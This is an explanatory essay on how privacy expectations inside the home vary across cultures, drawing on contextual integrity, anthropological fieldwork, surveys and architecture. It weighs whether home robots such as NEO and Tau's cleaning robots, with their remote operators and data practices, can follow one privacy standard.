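# Privacy at Home Across Cultures, and Whether Home Robots Can Follow One Standard

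## What can a home robot see, and what does "private" mean inside a home?

Privacy at home concerns who may enter each room, who may watch or overhear the people in it, who may handle their belongings, and who may pass on what they learn there. Households have different rules about these things. In some homes a child knocks before opening a parent's bedroom door, while in others three generations sleep in the same room. Some couples open each other's letters, and others would consider that a betrayal.

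A home robot is a machine that senses, moves and acts inside a home, wholly or partly under the control of an AI model. It has cameras, often microphones and sometimes hands. Its developer usually writes one set of behaviour rules for every buyer. Whether one set can work in every home depends on how much privacy at home differs between societies and between neighbours, and on whether a robot can find out each household's privacy rules.

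### The robots in homes in late 2026

Robot vacuums are the most familiar home robots, and many now carry a camera to steer around furniture. Godwin (2026) warns in *Robot vacuums have a major privacy problem you should be aware of* that they can capture a lot of information about a home. The best-known leak became public in 2022, when the journalist Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review that contract workers who labelled images for the vacuum maker iRobot had posted some of them in online groups. One image showed a woman sitting on the toilet. iRobot said the images came from development models, whose users had agreed to send video to the company.

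Humanoid robots add arms and hands. NEO, from the Californian company 1X, is 5 feet 6 inches tall and weighs 66 pounds (30 kg). 1X's product page, *NEO*, lists two fisheye cameras, four microphones that can locate sounds, and connections over Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 5G, which can reach the internet without the household's router. Owners talk to the robot through a built-in language model, and it keeps a memory of earlier conversations. *NEO Home Robot*, the launch announcement (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), describes a machine that recognises the ingredients on a kitchen counter and suggests a dish, keeps grocery lists, and opens the door to guests.

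1X explains in *NEO Factory* (2026) that a chip in the robot handles perception and decisions without heavy use of remote servers. This means less data has to leave the house for the robot to work, but it doesn't limit what 1X may collect. The Jerusalem Post reported that the company's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has argued that 1X needs customers' data to improve the product.

NEO has been slow to reach customers. 1X took orders for a year's production, 10,000 robots, within five days of the launch in October 2025. In April 2026 it was giving priority to its own staff, who test the robot in their homes, and promising the first customer deliveries by the end of the year. *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still called the robot "upcoming" in early November. Jang and colleagues planned to deliver mainly in the United States in 2026 and to open other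 markets from 2027, so American households will be the first to use NEO's privacy settings.

Figure, another Californian company, has put cameras in the palms and head of its Figure 03 and touch sensors in the fingertips, according to its *Introducing Helix 02*. A palm camera can film the inside of whatever the hand reaches into. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports results from September 2026 in which Figure's humanoids tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. They finished the whole task in 56% of trials. A version that Figure trained without its dataset of human behaviour finished it in 9%, and that gap largely explains why robot companies want footage from inside homes. In *Project Go-Big*, Figure announced that it was building a training dataset with Brookfield, a property owner with more than 100,000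 residential units.

Households can already hire a humanoid robot by the hour. Tau Robotics began sending robots to clean homes in San Francisco in late July 2026, charging $30 for a one-hour visit. *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (Min, 2026) reported in September that they had cleaned more than 50 apartments and condominiums in about a month. Tau's chief executive, Alex Koch, said in KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* that the company had a small fleet of eight robots, most of them for development work. A second San Francisco service, Gatsby, plans to use whichever manufacturer's robots are best, according to Gadget Review's *Gatsby’s Robot Housemaid Makes First U.S. House Call*. A customer of such a service has to consider both the company that runs the visit and the company that built the robot.

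Switching off a home robot's sensors is rarely a practical way to protect privacy. Amazon's wheeled home robot Astro has a button that cuts power to its microphones, cameras, and navigation and depth sensors, but Astro cannot move while they are off. Tau makes camera recording a condition of its service.

### What a remote operator sees

Current robots cannot do many chores without help from a remote operator, a person elsewhere who sees through the robot's cameras or steers it. Tau's operator watches a live feed from cameras on the robot's head and both wrists for the whole visit. The operator can speak to the residents through a loudspeaker but cannot hear them, because Tau has disabled the microphones. Tau also collects depth data, which record the layout of rooms and objects. The Gadgeteer (2026) reports that the company also logs every motion the operator makes.

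More people can view the footage later. According to KTVU, which cites Tau's website, they include the engineering team, outside firms that help store and process data, and, when a customer complains or something goes wrong, supervisors and support staff. *Самый дешевый андроид-уборщик в мире. Стартап моет квартиры ради тренировки моделей* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press account, also mentions contractors who label the images. Tau trains its models on the recordings as they are, "including unblurred faces", but promises never to run face recognition on them. It keeps the video indefinitely unless the customer asks for deletion. Even then, the company concedes that it cannot "un-train" a model already trained on a visit, and it keeps service records of each job for seven years.

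1X gives owners more say over the operator. For a chore that NEO cannot do, the owner books a 1X employee, who puts on a virtual-reality headset and takes over the robot's body and cameras, according to Fortune (2026). Remote operation was common in early demonstrations, and when a Wall Street Journal reporter tried the robot, it performed none of its tasks autonomously. Owners decide in an app when an operator may connect. The Jerusalem Post and The Robot Report describe two further controls, no-go zones and a function that blurs people in the image. Børnich acknowledges that a security breach remains possible. Even when people are blurred, the operator can still see the unmade bed, the pill bottles and the number of plates on the table.

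The operator doesn't have to be a company employee. 1X advertises that owners can pilot NEO from anywhere in the world with the app and a headset. A husband at his office could walk the robot into the kitchen where his wife is talking to a friend. A promise about what 1X employees may view would not protect her privacy from him.

### Four ways to intrude

Much of the argument about robots and privacy is about what data a company stores, for how long, and who can open it. A robot with legs and hands can intrude in four ways, and a storage rule addresses only some of them. Suppose a developer adopts a strict storage rule that requires the robot to delete all images and sound within a minute.

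A robot may *enter* a space where it shouldn't be. If it walks into a bedroom to collect the laundry while a couple are in bed, the harm is immediate and would be the same even if the robot stored nothing. Rules about which rooms a robot may enter help here. Tau's robots, for example, stay out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer opts in when booking.

It may *look or listen*. The deletion rule gives only partial protection here. It stops an engineer from replaying the moment someone stepped out of the shower, but an operator watching the live feed has already seen it.

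A home robot may *touch or move* things. If it tidies a desk and puts a private letter back in the wrong pile, it has disturbed the owner's things even if the video is deleted. PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* reports that Tau's robots skip any task involving medication or cash, a protection that no limit on how long video is kept could provide.

A home robot may also *tell* someone what it has seen or heard. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *It’s like a pet… but my pet doesn’t collect data about me*, presented families with a scene in which a woman called Anna asks a passing robot to remind her at seven the next morning to order balloons for Emma's surprise party. If Emma were in the kitchen at seven and the robot spoke the reminder aloud, she would learn about the party. Deleting the sound of Anna's voice would not prevent this, because the robot has to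 keep the content of her request overnight to remind her. Deletion does limit what a hacker or a curious relative could extract from the robot later, so the rule helps somewhat with telling, as it does with looking, but not with entry or touch.

### Norms, preferences and laws

Whether any of these acts is an intrusion depends on what people in the home expect. A norm is a group's shared expectation about what is acceptable. In many families, for example, people knock before opening a bathroom door. A preference belongs to one person, such as an uncle's wish that nobody dust his desk. A law is a rule that a state enforces whether or not the household agrees.

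People's expectations of privacy can differ from their legal protections. Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025), in *Is it always watching?*, interviewed people in the United States who firmly expected a robot with medical duties to keep their information confidential under HIPAA, the federal law that protects health records. Bell and colleagues point out that HIPAA does not cover such a robot.

The best-known account of privacy norms is contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in a 2004 article and developed in her book *Privacy in Context* (2010). In her view, privacy is kept when information flows as the norms of its setting allow, so she rejects a simple division of information into public and private. She argues that people share personal information all day and object when its flow breaks those norms. A patient who shows a doctor a rash expects the doctor to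 consult a colleague but would be appalled if the doctor called the patient's employer.

A full statement of such a norm specifies five parameters: the subject (the person the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the condition of transfer, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle. Conditions include "in confidence", "with the subject's consent" and "because a court has ordered it". A rule that omits a parameter is hard to apply. For example, "Health information is private" does not specify a recipient or a condition, so a robot that followed it literally could not remind a man to collect his wife's prescription.

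Suppose a grandmother lives with her daughter's family, and the robot brings her a heart tablet each morning. One morning she leaves the tablet on the saucer.

| Parameter | Acceptable flow | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The grandmother | The grandmother |
| Sender | The robot | The robot |
| Recipient | The daughter who looks after her | A neighbour who has come for tea |
| Type of information | She has not taken her heart tablet | She has not taken her heart tablet |
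| Condition of transfer | In confidence | In confidence |

The two flows differ only in who receives the information. Even if the neighbour keeps the secret, the grandmother has been wronged, because the norm that made the first flow acceptable holds between an ailing parent and the child who cares for her. In another house, a neighbour may be the carer and the daughter may be the person who must not find out. Under Nissenbaum's theory, the question takes the same form in every setting, but the answer depends on the setting's own norms. She gives established norms the benefit of the doubt, but accepts that a new practice can displace them if it better serves the purposes and values of the setting.

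The theory also needs a supplement for home robots, because it concerns flows of information and so fits looking, listening and telling. A robot that enters an empty bedroom or moves a letter it cannot read may not send information to anyone. Norms about entry and touch have their own parameters: who may enter which room and at what hour, and who may handle which object.

### Fixed rules, defaults and household rules

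A developer's answers to such questions belong in a specification, the written rules and priorities for how its AI system should behave. Some developers publish theirs. A specification can set fixed rules, which no household can switch off, and defaults, which the robot follows until someone in the household tells it otherwise. It can also allow household rules, which the people in a home set for that home.

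Tau's service terms include fixed rules, defaults and household rules, although they bind a human operator as well as an AI model. Recording and the ban on handling cash are fixed, so a customer can't get the cleaning without the cameras. Bedrooms and bathrooms are closed by default, but the customer can open them when booking. A customer can also make a household rule by marking the study, or a single cabinet, as off-limits, and Tau passes that rule to the operator before the visit.

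Not every fixed rule protects the household, though it is easy to assume so. The ban on handling cash does, and it also spares Tau some awkward accusations, but the recording rule exists because Tau wants training data. Anyone who proposes a fixed rule for every home therefore has to show whom it protects and why no household should be able to change it.

Default settings matter because they apply in every home where nobody changes them. They may also apply to bystanders, people the robot senses who neither own nor control it, such as a guest who doesn't know the settings exist.

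### What people have told researchers about household robots

Earlier research on smart speakers and similar devices showed that people who share a home worry about privacy to different degrees and disagree about how to control the device, and that people who never use a device still come within its range. Those devices mostly stay in one place. The two recent studies examine what changes when the microphone can follow people from room to room.

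Bell and colleagues interviewed 19 adults in the United States in March and April 2024, all of whom owned a smart-home device and had used an AI chatbot. The interviews concerned a hypothetical robot, described by a list of features that the researchers had compiled from five real products and presented as a company's prototype. About half of the interviewees did not know the term "social robot", and most explained it by comparison with something familiar, such as Alexa or ChatGPT. Their worries depended on the robot's job. They feared misinformation from a teaching robot and doubted the reliability of a medical one. They wanted a robot that dealt with children to ask permission each time it used a child's data. This is roughly what contextual integrity would predict, since it holds that the same sensors can be acceptable for one purpose and suspect for another.

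In July and August 2025, Li and colleagues brought 15 US households, 36 people in all, into a laboratory that resembled a living room. Eight of the households had children under 18. Participants met a wheeled robot called Temi, which a researcher openly steered. Each household marked on its own floor plan where a robot could go, talked through scenes like the one with Anna, and then reviewed the plan to see whether anyone had changed their mind.

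The families trusted neither the robot nor its manufacturer with their data. Some of their requests would suit any smart device, such as local storage, a camera cover, and a clear signal when a sensor is on. Others make sense only for a machine that moves, such as rooms it cannot enter at certain times of day, set paths, and a "safe zone" where it waits between tasks. The families also wanted protection from one another. Each person would have a profile behind a login, only the people a recording concerns could open it, and notifications would go only to the relevant person. In Nissenbaum's terms, these families were specifying recipients inside the home, which a company's promise not to sell data does not cover.

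The same families who wanted these controls said they might not adopt them in a robot of their own. Their decision would depend on whether the robot was useful enough to justify the loss of privacy or the effort of preventing it, how attached they became to it, whether they quarreled over who managed it, and how their feelings changed as they lived with it. Households may therefore leave the controls they want unused, which is a risk for any scheme that relies on them to set their own rules.

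Both studies are small, and neither followed people who had lived with such a robot. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* reports a larger but much rougher poll of the site's WhatsApp followers about NEO, a robot that learns from data in the home. Of the 870 people who answered, 409 were unsure but liked the idea of a housekeeping robot, 340 called it a total breach of privacy, and 48 were happy for NEO to train in their homes. Because respondents were followers of a technology site who chose to answer, they are not a representative sample of the public.

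Geography is the more serious limit, because all 55 participants in the two studies lived in the United States. Three-quarters of the people in Li and colleagues' sample were white, and 14 of the 15 households included an adult with a four-year degree. Bell and colleagues cite one geographically broader analysis, which covered home robot reviews on YouTube and the Chinese video site Bilibili. Privacy concerns made up 7% of the comments, but that figure does not show which rooms those viewers would have closed to a robot.

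## Do all societies keep some things private at home?

A developer could write one privacy rule for every home if people everywhere kept the same things private. In 1977 the American social psychologist Irwin Altman reviewed detailed accounts by anthropologists who had lived in homes from the Arctic to the Sahara to see whether privacy exists in every culture. He concluded that people everywhere regulate who has access to them, but that each culture does so in its own way.

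### Altman's argument

Altman defined privacy as "selective control of access to the self" (quoted in van der Geest 2018, *Lying in defence of privacy*). The control is selective because a person may want company in the morning and quiet after lunch. They have privacy when the contact they get matches the contact they want. Altman would therefore say that privacy regulation fails for a widow who wants visitors but has none, as well as for people in an overcrowded bedroom.

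People regulate contact with others by shutting doors, but also through words, tone of voice, posture, distance, claims to a particular spot, and customs that everyone around them knows. Someone who looks only for walls and doors will conclude that a society without them has no privacy. To avoid this mistake, Altman examined societies that seemed to have almost no privacy, others that seemed to have a great deal, and close relationships such as those between spouses, in-laws, and parents and children. In each case he looked for ways people opened or closed themselves to others, and he always found some.

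### What does the work of a wall

Altman's best-known case of apparently minimal privacy is the Mehinaku of central Brazil (he spelled the name "Mehinacu"). An encyclopedia entry, *Mehinaku*, counts about 135 of them in 1989, nearly all in one village. Their houses stand in a circle around a plaza. Several families hang their hammocks in each house, which is a single undivided space about 30 metres long. According to Intercontinental Cry, villagers can recognise one another's footprints. The anthropologist Thomas Gregor, in his book *Mehinaku*, compared the village to a theatre in the round.

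Altman took the case from a 1971 essay, "Privacy: A Cultural View", by John Roberts and Gregor. Villagers used secret paths and clearings in the woods to get away from the others. Custom also limited contact inside the village. Michael Heckenberger reports that in houses in the same region, the Upper Xingu, residents use both doors but visitors use only the front one. Visitors stay in the shared centre of the house, and the families live at either end. Adolescents spend several years behind a partition, where they must speak softly, and may not go outdoors in daylight. The villagers also hold back in what they say. Theft is frequent, and a victim may complain aloud in the plaza, but naming the suspect would be a worse offence than the theft.

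Altman relied on the anthropologist Clifford Geertz for his account of Java and Bali. The Javanese families Geertz described lived in unfenced houses with thin bamboo walls, and neighbours wandered in through much of the day. People kept their distance by being polite and hiding their feelings, even from close relatives. On Bali, high walls surrounded the family compound and outsiders rarely came in, while the people inside were warm and unguarded with each other. The comparison supports Altman better than either island could alone, because people seem to rely more on manners for privacy when their walls provide less of it. But this is one observer's impression of two islands, and Geertz measured neither the walls nor the reserve.

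Tuareg men in the Sahara use a veil as a barrier, covering their faces so that little more than the eyes and nose shows. The anthropologist Robert Murphy argued that the veil puts some social distance between a man and the people he deals with, without isolating him or making him anonymous, since everyone knows who he is. He pulls it higher in front of those he must treat with respect, such as his in-laws.

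*A Cross-Cultural Analysis of Homes* (Gauvain and Altman, 2018), based on a 1981 chapter, contains more examples. Many are signals a stranger could easily miss.

| People and place | Signal | What it tells others |
|---|---|---|
| Tarong, Philippines | The family has pushed the ladder away from the porch | It is evening or nobody is home, so do not visit |
| Iroquois, North America | A stick or pole leans at a slant | The occupant is away, and only residents may enter |
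| Hare, north-west Canada | No smoke rises from the chimney at night | Do not disturb the household |
| Justlahuaca, Mexico | A low partition stands across the doorway | The family is away or has closed the house for the night |
| Rajput women in Khalapur, India | A woman turns her back on the shared courtyard | She is eating and may be left alone |
| Sea Dayak longhouse, Indonesia | Evening comes | The shared gallery outside each apartment now belongs to its residents |

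Sometimes privacy depends only on other people's restraint. In *What's private depends on who you are and where you live*, the anthropologist Wilk (2019) describes one-room Kekchi Maya homes in Belize, where people kept their modesty because nobody looked, and callers waited about 20 feet (6 metres) away. This kind of privacy is the easiest for a home robot to destroy, because its cameras film whatever is in front of them, including a person everyone else is avoiding looking at. A robot that treated an open doorway as permission to enter would also be wrong in several of these places.

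### Could the argument ever fail?

Writers on the Mehinaku largely agree about what happens in the village but disagree about whether a secret path or a tactful silence counts as privacy. The publisher's summary of Gregor's book says the villagers lack privacy, and Intercontinental Cry goes further, finding "no provision for privacy" in their social arrangements. The encyclopedia entry calls privacy "difficult to obtain". Altman uses the same villagers as an example of people regulating their privacy.

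This points to the main weakness in Altman's argument. If every custom that ever limits contact counts as regulating privacy, no society could lack it, because people cannot live together if everyone always has access to everyone else. A researcher who finds no walls can look for etiquette or, failing that, lies. Gauvain and Altman say at the outset that they expect to find both individual and social forces in every culture, and then they illustrate that expectation with examples. They don't describe looking for a society that would prove them wrong.

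Altman's supposedly universal definition may also be more American than it looks. Christena Nippert-Eng's *Privacy in the United States* draws on interviews with 74 mostly middle- and upper-middle-class people in 2001 and 2002. She found that privacy in the United States largely means people feeling in control of who has access to what they consider private, which is close to Altman's definition. Van der Geest cites the anthropologist Fadwa El Guindi, who studied Arab society, as one of those who regard "privacy" as a Western concept that reflects an individualistic way of life.

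The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson raised a different doubt in 1975. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued that other rights, especially those over property and one's own body, can explain everything people protect as private. She could point to the Hare, who share one-room houses but never remove the things that mark a relative's sleeping place, perhaps only out of respect for property.

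Altman's defenders have good answers to some of these objections. Thomson's reduction doesn't fit Java well, since a man who hides his anger from his brother is protecting neither his property nor his body. According to the encyclopedia, most theorists still find privacy a meaningful concept. Van der Geest answers the charge of ethnocentrism by arguing that, while it may be ethnocentric to impose the concept on cultures that seem to lack individualism, it is equally ethnocentric to deny that their members have a sense of privacy. He cites a very poor village in Malawi where people knew almost everything about each other but still tried to hide food, soap and batteries from their neighbours, partly to avoid having to share them.

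The charge that no evidence could prove the theory wrong is harder to answer, but it is much weaker once the theory is split into separate claims. One is that people everywhere get about as much privacy as they want, and this is false. Van der Geest's late colleague Klaas van der Veen, who did fieldwork in India, used to insist that people with hardly any privacy were desperate for it. Westin's *Social and Political Dimensions of Privacy* (2003) adds that privacy often depends on power and status, because the rich, unlike the poor, can withdraw when they like. A weaker claim is that people everywhere *want* some control over others' access to them. The Indian evidence supports this, although a few cases cannot establish it for everyone.

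The most important claim for a robot is that every society *recognises* some limits on access, so that a person who ignores them does wrong. It would be false if an anthropologist found a community where anyone could enter, watch, handle and repeat anything at any hour and nobody minded. Not all of Altman's examples support it. A Mehinaku couple's secret path works because others don't know about it, which is different from having a right to be left alone. The adolescent behind the partition cannot choose to come out, so that custom fits badly with "selective control". The rule about the front door and the refusal to name a thief do support the claim. So does a belief van der Geest reports from rural Tanzania, that neighbours who talk about a quarrel next door can make someone in that house ill.

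Barrington Moore, an American sociologist, was more guarded in his book *Privacy* (1984), which draws on ethnographies of small societies and sources on ancient Athens, the Hebrew Bible and early China. He thought that people everywhere sometimes want relief from the demands of others, but that society creates this need and shapes its strength. Van der Geest agrees that a longing for some privacy is universal, but concedes that nobody has tested this statistically across the world. His own view rests on the few anthropological observations he could find.

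The evidence is good enough for a developer to expect some privacy limits in any home. It is much less useful for predicting what those limits are, even from one rich country to another with similar houses.

### Dignity in Europe, liberty in the United States

In *The Two Western Cultures of Privacy* (2004), the legal scholar James Whitman compared the United States with France and Germany. He argued that continental Europeans understand privacy mainly as a matter of dignity. They want to control their image, name and reputation, and they most fear public humiliation by the press or anyone else who might expose them. Americans, he argued, understand privacy mainly as liberty from the state, above all in their own homes, and most fear intrusion by the police.

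Americans and Europeans each tolerate things that alarm the other. Whitman noted that Americans let lenders circulate detailed credit histories, which offends many Europeans, while officials in continental Europe can veto the name parents choose for a baby, which Americans find hard to believe. He traced the European view to the way ordinary people gradually gained the protection of personal honour that had once belonged to aristocrats. The American view grew out of constitutional limits on searches. Whitman presented this as a difference of emphasis, and both views have supporters on both sides of the Atlantic.

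A home robot could violate either dignity or liberty. When contractors posted an image a robot vacuum had taken of a woman on the toilet, they violated her dignity, though no government was involved. If police obtained a robot's recordings of a living room without a warrant, the objection would be about liberty, even if the footage showed only a man reading. A developer who thinks mainly about one of these dangers may protect customers poorly against the other. Whitman's evidence comes mostly from law and public debate, so it doesn't show whether a French teenager is more likely than an American one to expect a knock on the bedroom door.

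### What 90 societies agree about in public

The broadest recent evidence on everyday norms comes from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, which surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies between July 2023 and May 2024. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The researchers combined 15 behaviours, such as laughing, arguing, kissing, eating and using a mobile phone, with 10 situations to produce 150 scenarios. Participants rated a random selection of these on a six-point scale from "extremely inappropriate" to "extremely appropriate". On average, about 54 people in each society rated each scenario.

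Societies ranked the scenarios in much the same order. In Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms*, lead researcher Kimmo Eriksson gives the example of listening to music on headphones, which people all over the world consider wrong at a funeral and fine on the street. The situation made far more difference than the society. People also largely agreed on why someone might object to a behaviour. The researchers divided the societies into two halves by their moral values and found a correlation of 0.96 between how often people in each half called a given scenario vulgar.

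The remaining differences are related to a society's "individualistic morality", the priority its members give to care and liberty over loyalty, authority and purity. Eriksson and colleagues scored this by asking participants to choose between wrongs, such as causing someone pain or being disloyal to one's kin. Scores ran from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden. Societies with higher scores were more permissive overall, especially about behaviour that people find vulgar, but relatively stricter about behaviour that people find inconsiderate.

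The average rating was 0.28 points higher for each additional point of individualistic morality. Across the range from Ethiopia to Sweden, this amounts to about 0.9 points on a six-point scale. Eriksson and colleagues reasonably call the variation between societies relatively small, but a gap of that size could move a rating from "slightly appropriate" to "slightly inappropriate".

The study's ten situations were a funeral, a library, a workplace, a job interview, a restaurant, a public park, a city sidewalk, a bus, a cinema and a party. Only the party might have been in someone's home, and the survey didn't specify where it was. The behaviours also didn't include entering another person's room, opening a drawer, reading a letter or repeating something overheard. The study therefore cannot show whether societies agree about any of the things a home robot might do wrong.

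The agreement may not carry over to the home. Strangers share buses and libraries, so they need rules that everyone can guess, but a family can keep rules that no outsider would guess because few outsiders have to follow them. The finding that situations matter more than societies also depends on which situations the researchers compared. A funeral and a party are very different occasions, while two bedrooms on the same corridor can look alike to a visitor even if one is open to everybody and the other is closed.

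Household privacy depends heavily on who is present, and the published results leave that out too. Some scenarios in the questionnaire varied the people involved, such as the sex of the person acting, but the researchers are saving those results for a later report. They had to drop the questions about kissing in Saudi Arabia and those about kissing and flirting in Kuwait, so they have no answers there on the behaviours most closely related to modesty.

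### What each method can establish

An anthropologist who lives with a family can see customs that nobody would think to mention in an interview. Van der Geest argues that people's words have no fixed meaning outside their context. Someone who answers a question about private life may be joking, lying or trying to get rid of the visitor, and the best way to tell is to be there. Fieldwork can show that a custom exists and how it works, but it is much worse at showing how many households follow it, and readers have to trust one observer's interpretation.

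Questionnaires about private matters can produce very unreliable answers, as Van der Geest found in Ghana in 1973. He lived with a large family for a year while studying sexual relationships and birth control, and came to know a lot about his hosts. Because his teachers wanted larger numbers, he also had nurses question 179 women from the town at a child welfare clinic. Six of the women belonged to his host family. When he compared their answers with what he knew about them, he found they had "lied profusely", mostly to keep the nurses' respect.

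This was an extreme case, because he admits that the women had not given informed consent, and one of the topics was abortion, which was a crime. But any survey about privacy at home has a milder form of the same problem, because its questions intrude on the privacy it is trying to measure. Longer interviews, like Nippert-Eng's, better bring out people's reasons and their own vocabulary, but they still record only what people are willing to tell a researcher.

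Of these methods, only surveys allow researchers to ask the same question in 90 societies, but the people who answer are often unrepresentative. In the Global Study, 55% of participants said they were students, 23.5% said they were not, and the rest gave no information; the average age was 27. Eriksson and colleagues found only negligible differences in moral values between students and others. Their results for religious belief and for attitudes to divorce, abortion and homosexuality also matched representative surveys fairly well. This is reassuring about values in general, but less so about privacy at home, because many students live under their parents' rules or in shared flats and may never have had to decide what a guest, a cleaner or a grandparent is allowed to see.

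The problem with the fieldwork is its age. Five of Gauvain and Altman's communities, including Tarong and Khalapur, come from books published in 1966 as part of a single project on child-rearing. Moore saw an advantage in using evidence from books on other subjects, because a writer who isn't thinking about privacy is less likely to distort the facts to fit a theory of it. Van der Geest replies that someone who later searches those books for evidence about privacy may distort the facts instead. Gauvain and Altman relied on their own informal observations of a limited range of homes for the American suburbs.

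Some norms change slowly. When Eriksson and colleagues compared their ratings with a survey from 2000 to 2003, they found little change in 22 societies, although crying had become more acceptable in all of them. But the gap since the older ethnographies is much longer, and houses can change faster than norms. Even the isolated Mehinaku had nearly twenty bicycles by 1989 and had far more contact with neighbouring tribes.

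Newer fieldwork on privacy itself is scarce. Privacy and Personality's *The catalyst* (2016) describes a project, inspired by Moore's first chapter, among indigenous communities in Brazil, Kenya, Borneo and peninsular Malaysia. At the time, the project's author still hoped to publish the results. Peacock (2025) still calls the anthropology of privacy "absent" in the title of *Scatological Humour and the Absent Anthropology of Privacy*.

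## Which rooms are private, and from whom?

Architects and anthropologists have studied house plans and recorded where everyone sleeps. This evidence is more exact than general accounts of privacy because an observer can count the doors a visitor passes through or the people who sleep in one room. It shows that closed rooms can protect different people. In some homes they keep male visitors away from the women of the family, and in others a teenage son can keep his mother out of his bedroom.

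### Separate doors for men and women

Many Qatari homes have a majlis, a sitting room for guests. Visit Qatar's *Majlis culture in Qatar* places it near the entrance. Qatar Skeptic's *qatari homes* (2014), an anonymous blog post, describes houses where the men's majlis has its own door in the outer wall, so male guests don't have to use the main entrance. The blogger toured a friend's new house during construction and expected never to go inside again after the family moved in. Women receive their friends in a second majlis inside the house. A woman on her first visit may therefore be allowed further into the house than a man who is an old friend of the owner, and a robot that applied the same rule to both would treat one of them incorrectly.

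For *Domains of privacy and hospitality in Arab Gulf homes* (2011), Sobh and Belk observed and interviewed 24 middle-class Qatari homeowners in Doha. These families highly valued both privacy and hospitality, which seem to conflict. A majlis with its own door makes it easier to have both, because a man can entertain generously without opening the family's rooms to guests. The homeowners also used privacy to display their status. *Privacy and gendered spaces in Arab Gulf homes* (2011), by the same researchers, connects the separation of men and women with national and religious identity in a country where foreigners far outnumber citizens. This connection may help explain why the separation has survived so much new wealth.

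The division is much older. For *An Investigation into the concept of Privacy in Contemporary Saudi houses*, AlKhateeb (2015) interviewed women in eastern Saudi Arabia and also looked back at tents, where a partition separated a private part from a public one. In *Women's spaces in the vernacular Qatari courtyard house*, AL-Mohannadi, Furlan and Grosvald (2023) analysed how the rooms of older Qatari houses connect. They argue that the women's spaces were the least connected to the rest of the house, mainly because of privacy norms and the separation of the sexes.

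Al Balushi and De Siqueira observe in *Gender Oriented Spaces in Modern Muslim Cities*, a study of Oman, that spaces in Arab Muslim cities tend to count as private or public depending on who is using them. On that view, a family hall can change from private to public for the half hour that an electrician is working in it.

None of these studies shows how many Gulf families have two entrances today. Sobh and Belk chose homeowners, but a young couple in a rented flat may have only one sitting room, so husband and wife have to take turns using it when friends visit.

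### English doors and Japanese thresholds

The sociologist Ritsuko Ozaki compared England and Japan in *Housing as a Reflection of Culture* (2002). Houses in both countries had come to allow more privacy. English homes did more for personal privacy, which lets one member of a family withdraw from the others, as a teenager does by shutting the bedroom door. In Japan the main concern was still keeping the family as a whole private from outsiders.

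Ronald describes that boundary in detail in *Privatization, commodification and transformation in Japanese housing* (2009). Where a family has the space and money, a wall surrounds the plot, and neighbours leave an awkward gap between their houses to avoid sharing a wall. Behind the front door is the genkan, a hard-floored vestibule where people take off their shoes before stepping up into the home. A caller standing there is indoors but hasn't yet entered the family's space. Ozaki and J. R. Lewis argue in *Boundaries and the meaning of social space* (2006) that this division between inside and outside also shapes how Japanese people relate to one another.

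In an older house, sliding screens served as interior walls. They varied in opacity, so a family could choose how much to separate two rooms, but nobody could lock them. The philosopher Tetsuro Watsuji wrote in 1935 that such screens divide a house only within a "unity of mutual trust", unlike the thick walls and stout doors of Europe. His account is better evidence of an ideal than of how families lived, and Ronald notes that nationalist writers emphasized the link between house, family and nation.

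Japanese homes have changed a great deal since then. Private bedrooms were still rare between the wars, when families slept together or with only removable paper walls between them. From the mid-1950s a public corporation built concrete flats with solid walls and separate bedrooms, on the democratic principle that every member of the household should have their own space. The typical flat had two rooms and a kitchen big enough for a table, in about 35 square metres (377 square feet). Households also shrank, and the share made up of one person or just a couple rose from 21.8% in 1970 to 49.1% in 2005. Ozaki's contrast between family and personal privacy therefore has little relevance to many Japanese homes now.

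Many newer homes keep one room with tatami, the traditional straw matting. Ronald suggests that the room survives partly because it can serve as both an informal family room and a formal place to receive guests. *The Japanese Traditional House* (2026) makes a similar point about older houses, where movable screens let a family adapt the same space for everyday life or a ritual.

### Homes with one room

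A family that lives in a single room cannot keep a guest out of the bedroom, but sleeping positions can provide some of the separation that a door would. In old Irish households that slept side by side, each person had a fixed place, according to the historian Roger Ekirch, whom Fatherly's *Nighty Night* cites. Daughters lay by the far wall and strangers came last in the row, so a visitor could share the family's bed and still be as far as possible from the girls.

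Timing and warning sounds also help protect privacy. Fatherly reports that some Amazonian couples sleep in separate hammocks and go to the gardens for sex. In north Indian village houses, a man traditionally coughs before stepping into the courtyard where the women are sitting, so they have time to cover their faces. Kekchi Maya callers keep their distance from a one-room house, which also gives the people inside a chance to get ready.

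These customs are hard to translate into settings for a robot. Tau's opt-in rule for bedrooms is a sensible default for a three-bedroom apartment in San Francisco. In a one-room home, the same default would keep the robot out altogether, and opting in would give it access to the whole home at all hours.

### Who sleeps beside whom

William Caudill and David Plath studied sleeping arrangements in Tokyo, Kyoto and Matsumoto in the early 1960s. *Infant sleeping arrangements and cultural values among contemporary Japanese mothers* (Shimizu, Park and Greenfield, 2014) reports that in that study, 90% of infants aged three to four months slept in the same room as their mothers and 10% slept alone. Sharing bedding was less common. In 73 families with two children, 10% of the infants and 26% of the older children, whose median age was three, slept in their parents' bedding. Caudill and Plath took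 the arrangement as a sign that Japanese families valued interdependence, while American parents who put babies in their own rooms valued independence.

Some researchers attribute the Japanese custom of parents and children sleeping together to small houses, but Tahhan (2016) puts more weight on closeness. The child often lies between the parents, an arrangement named after the three strokes of the character for "river". In some families this continues until the child is fifteen.

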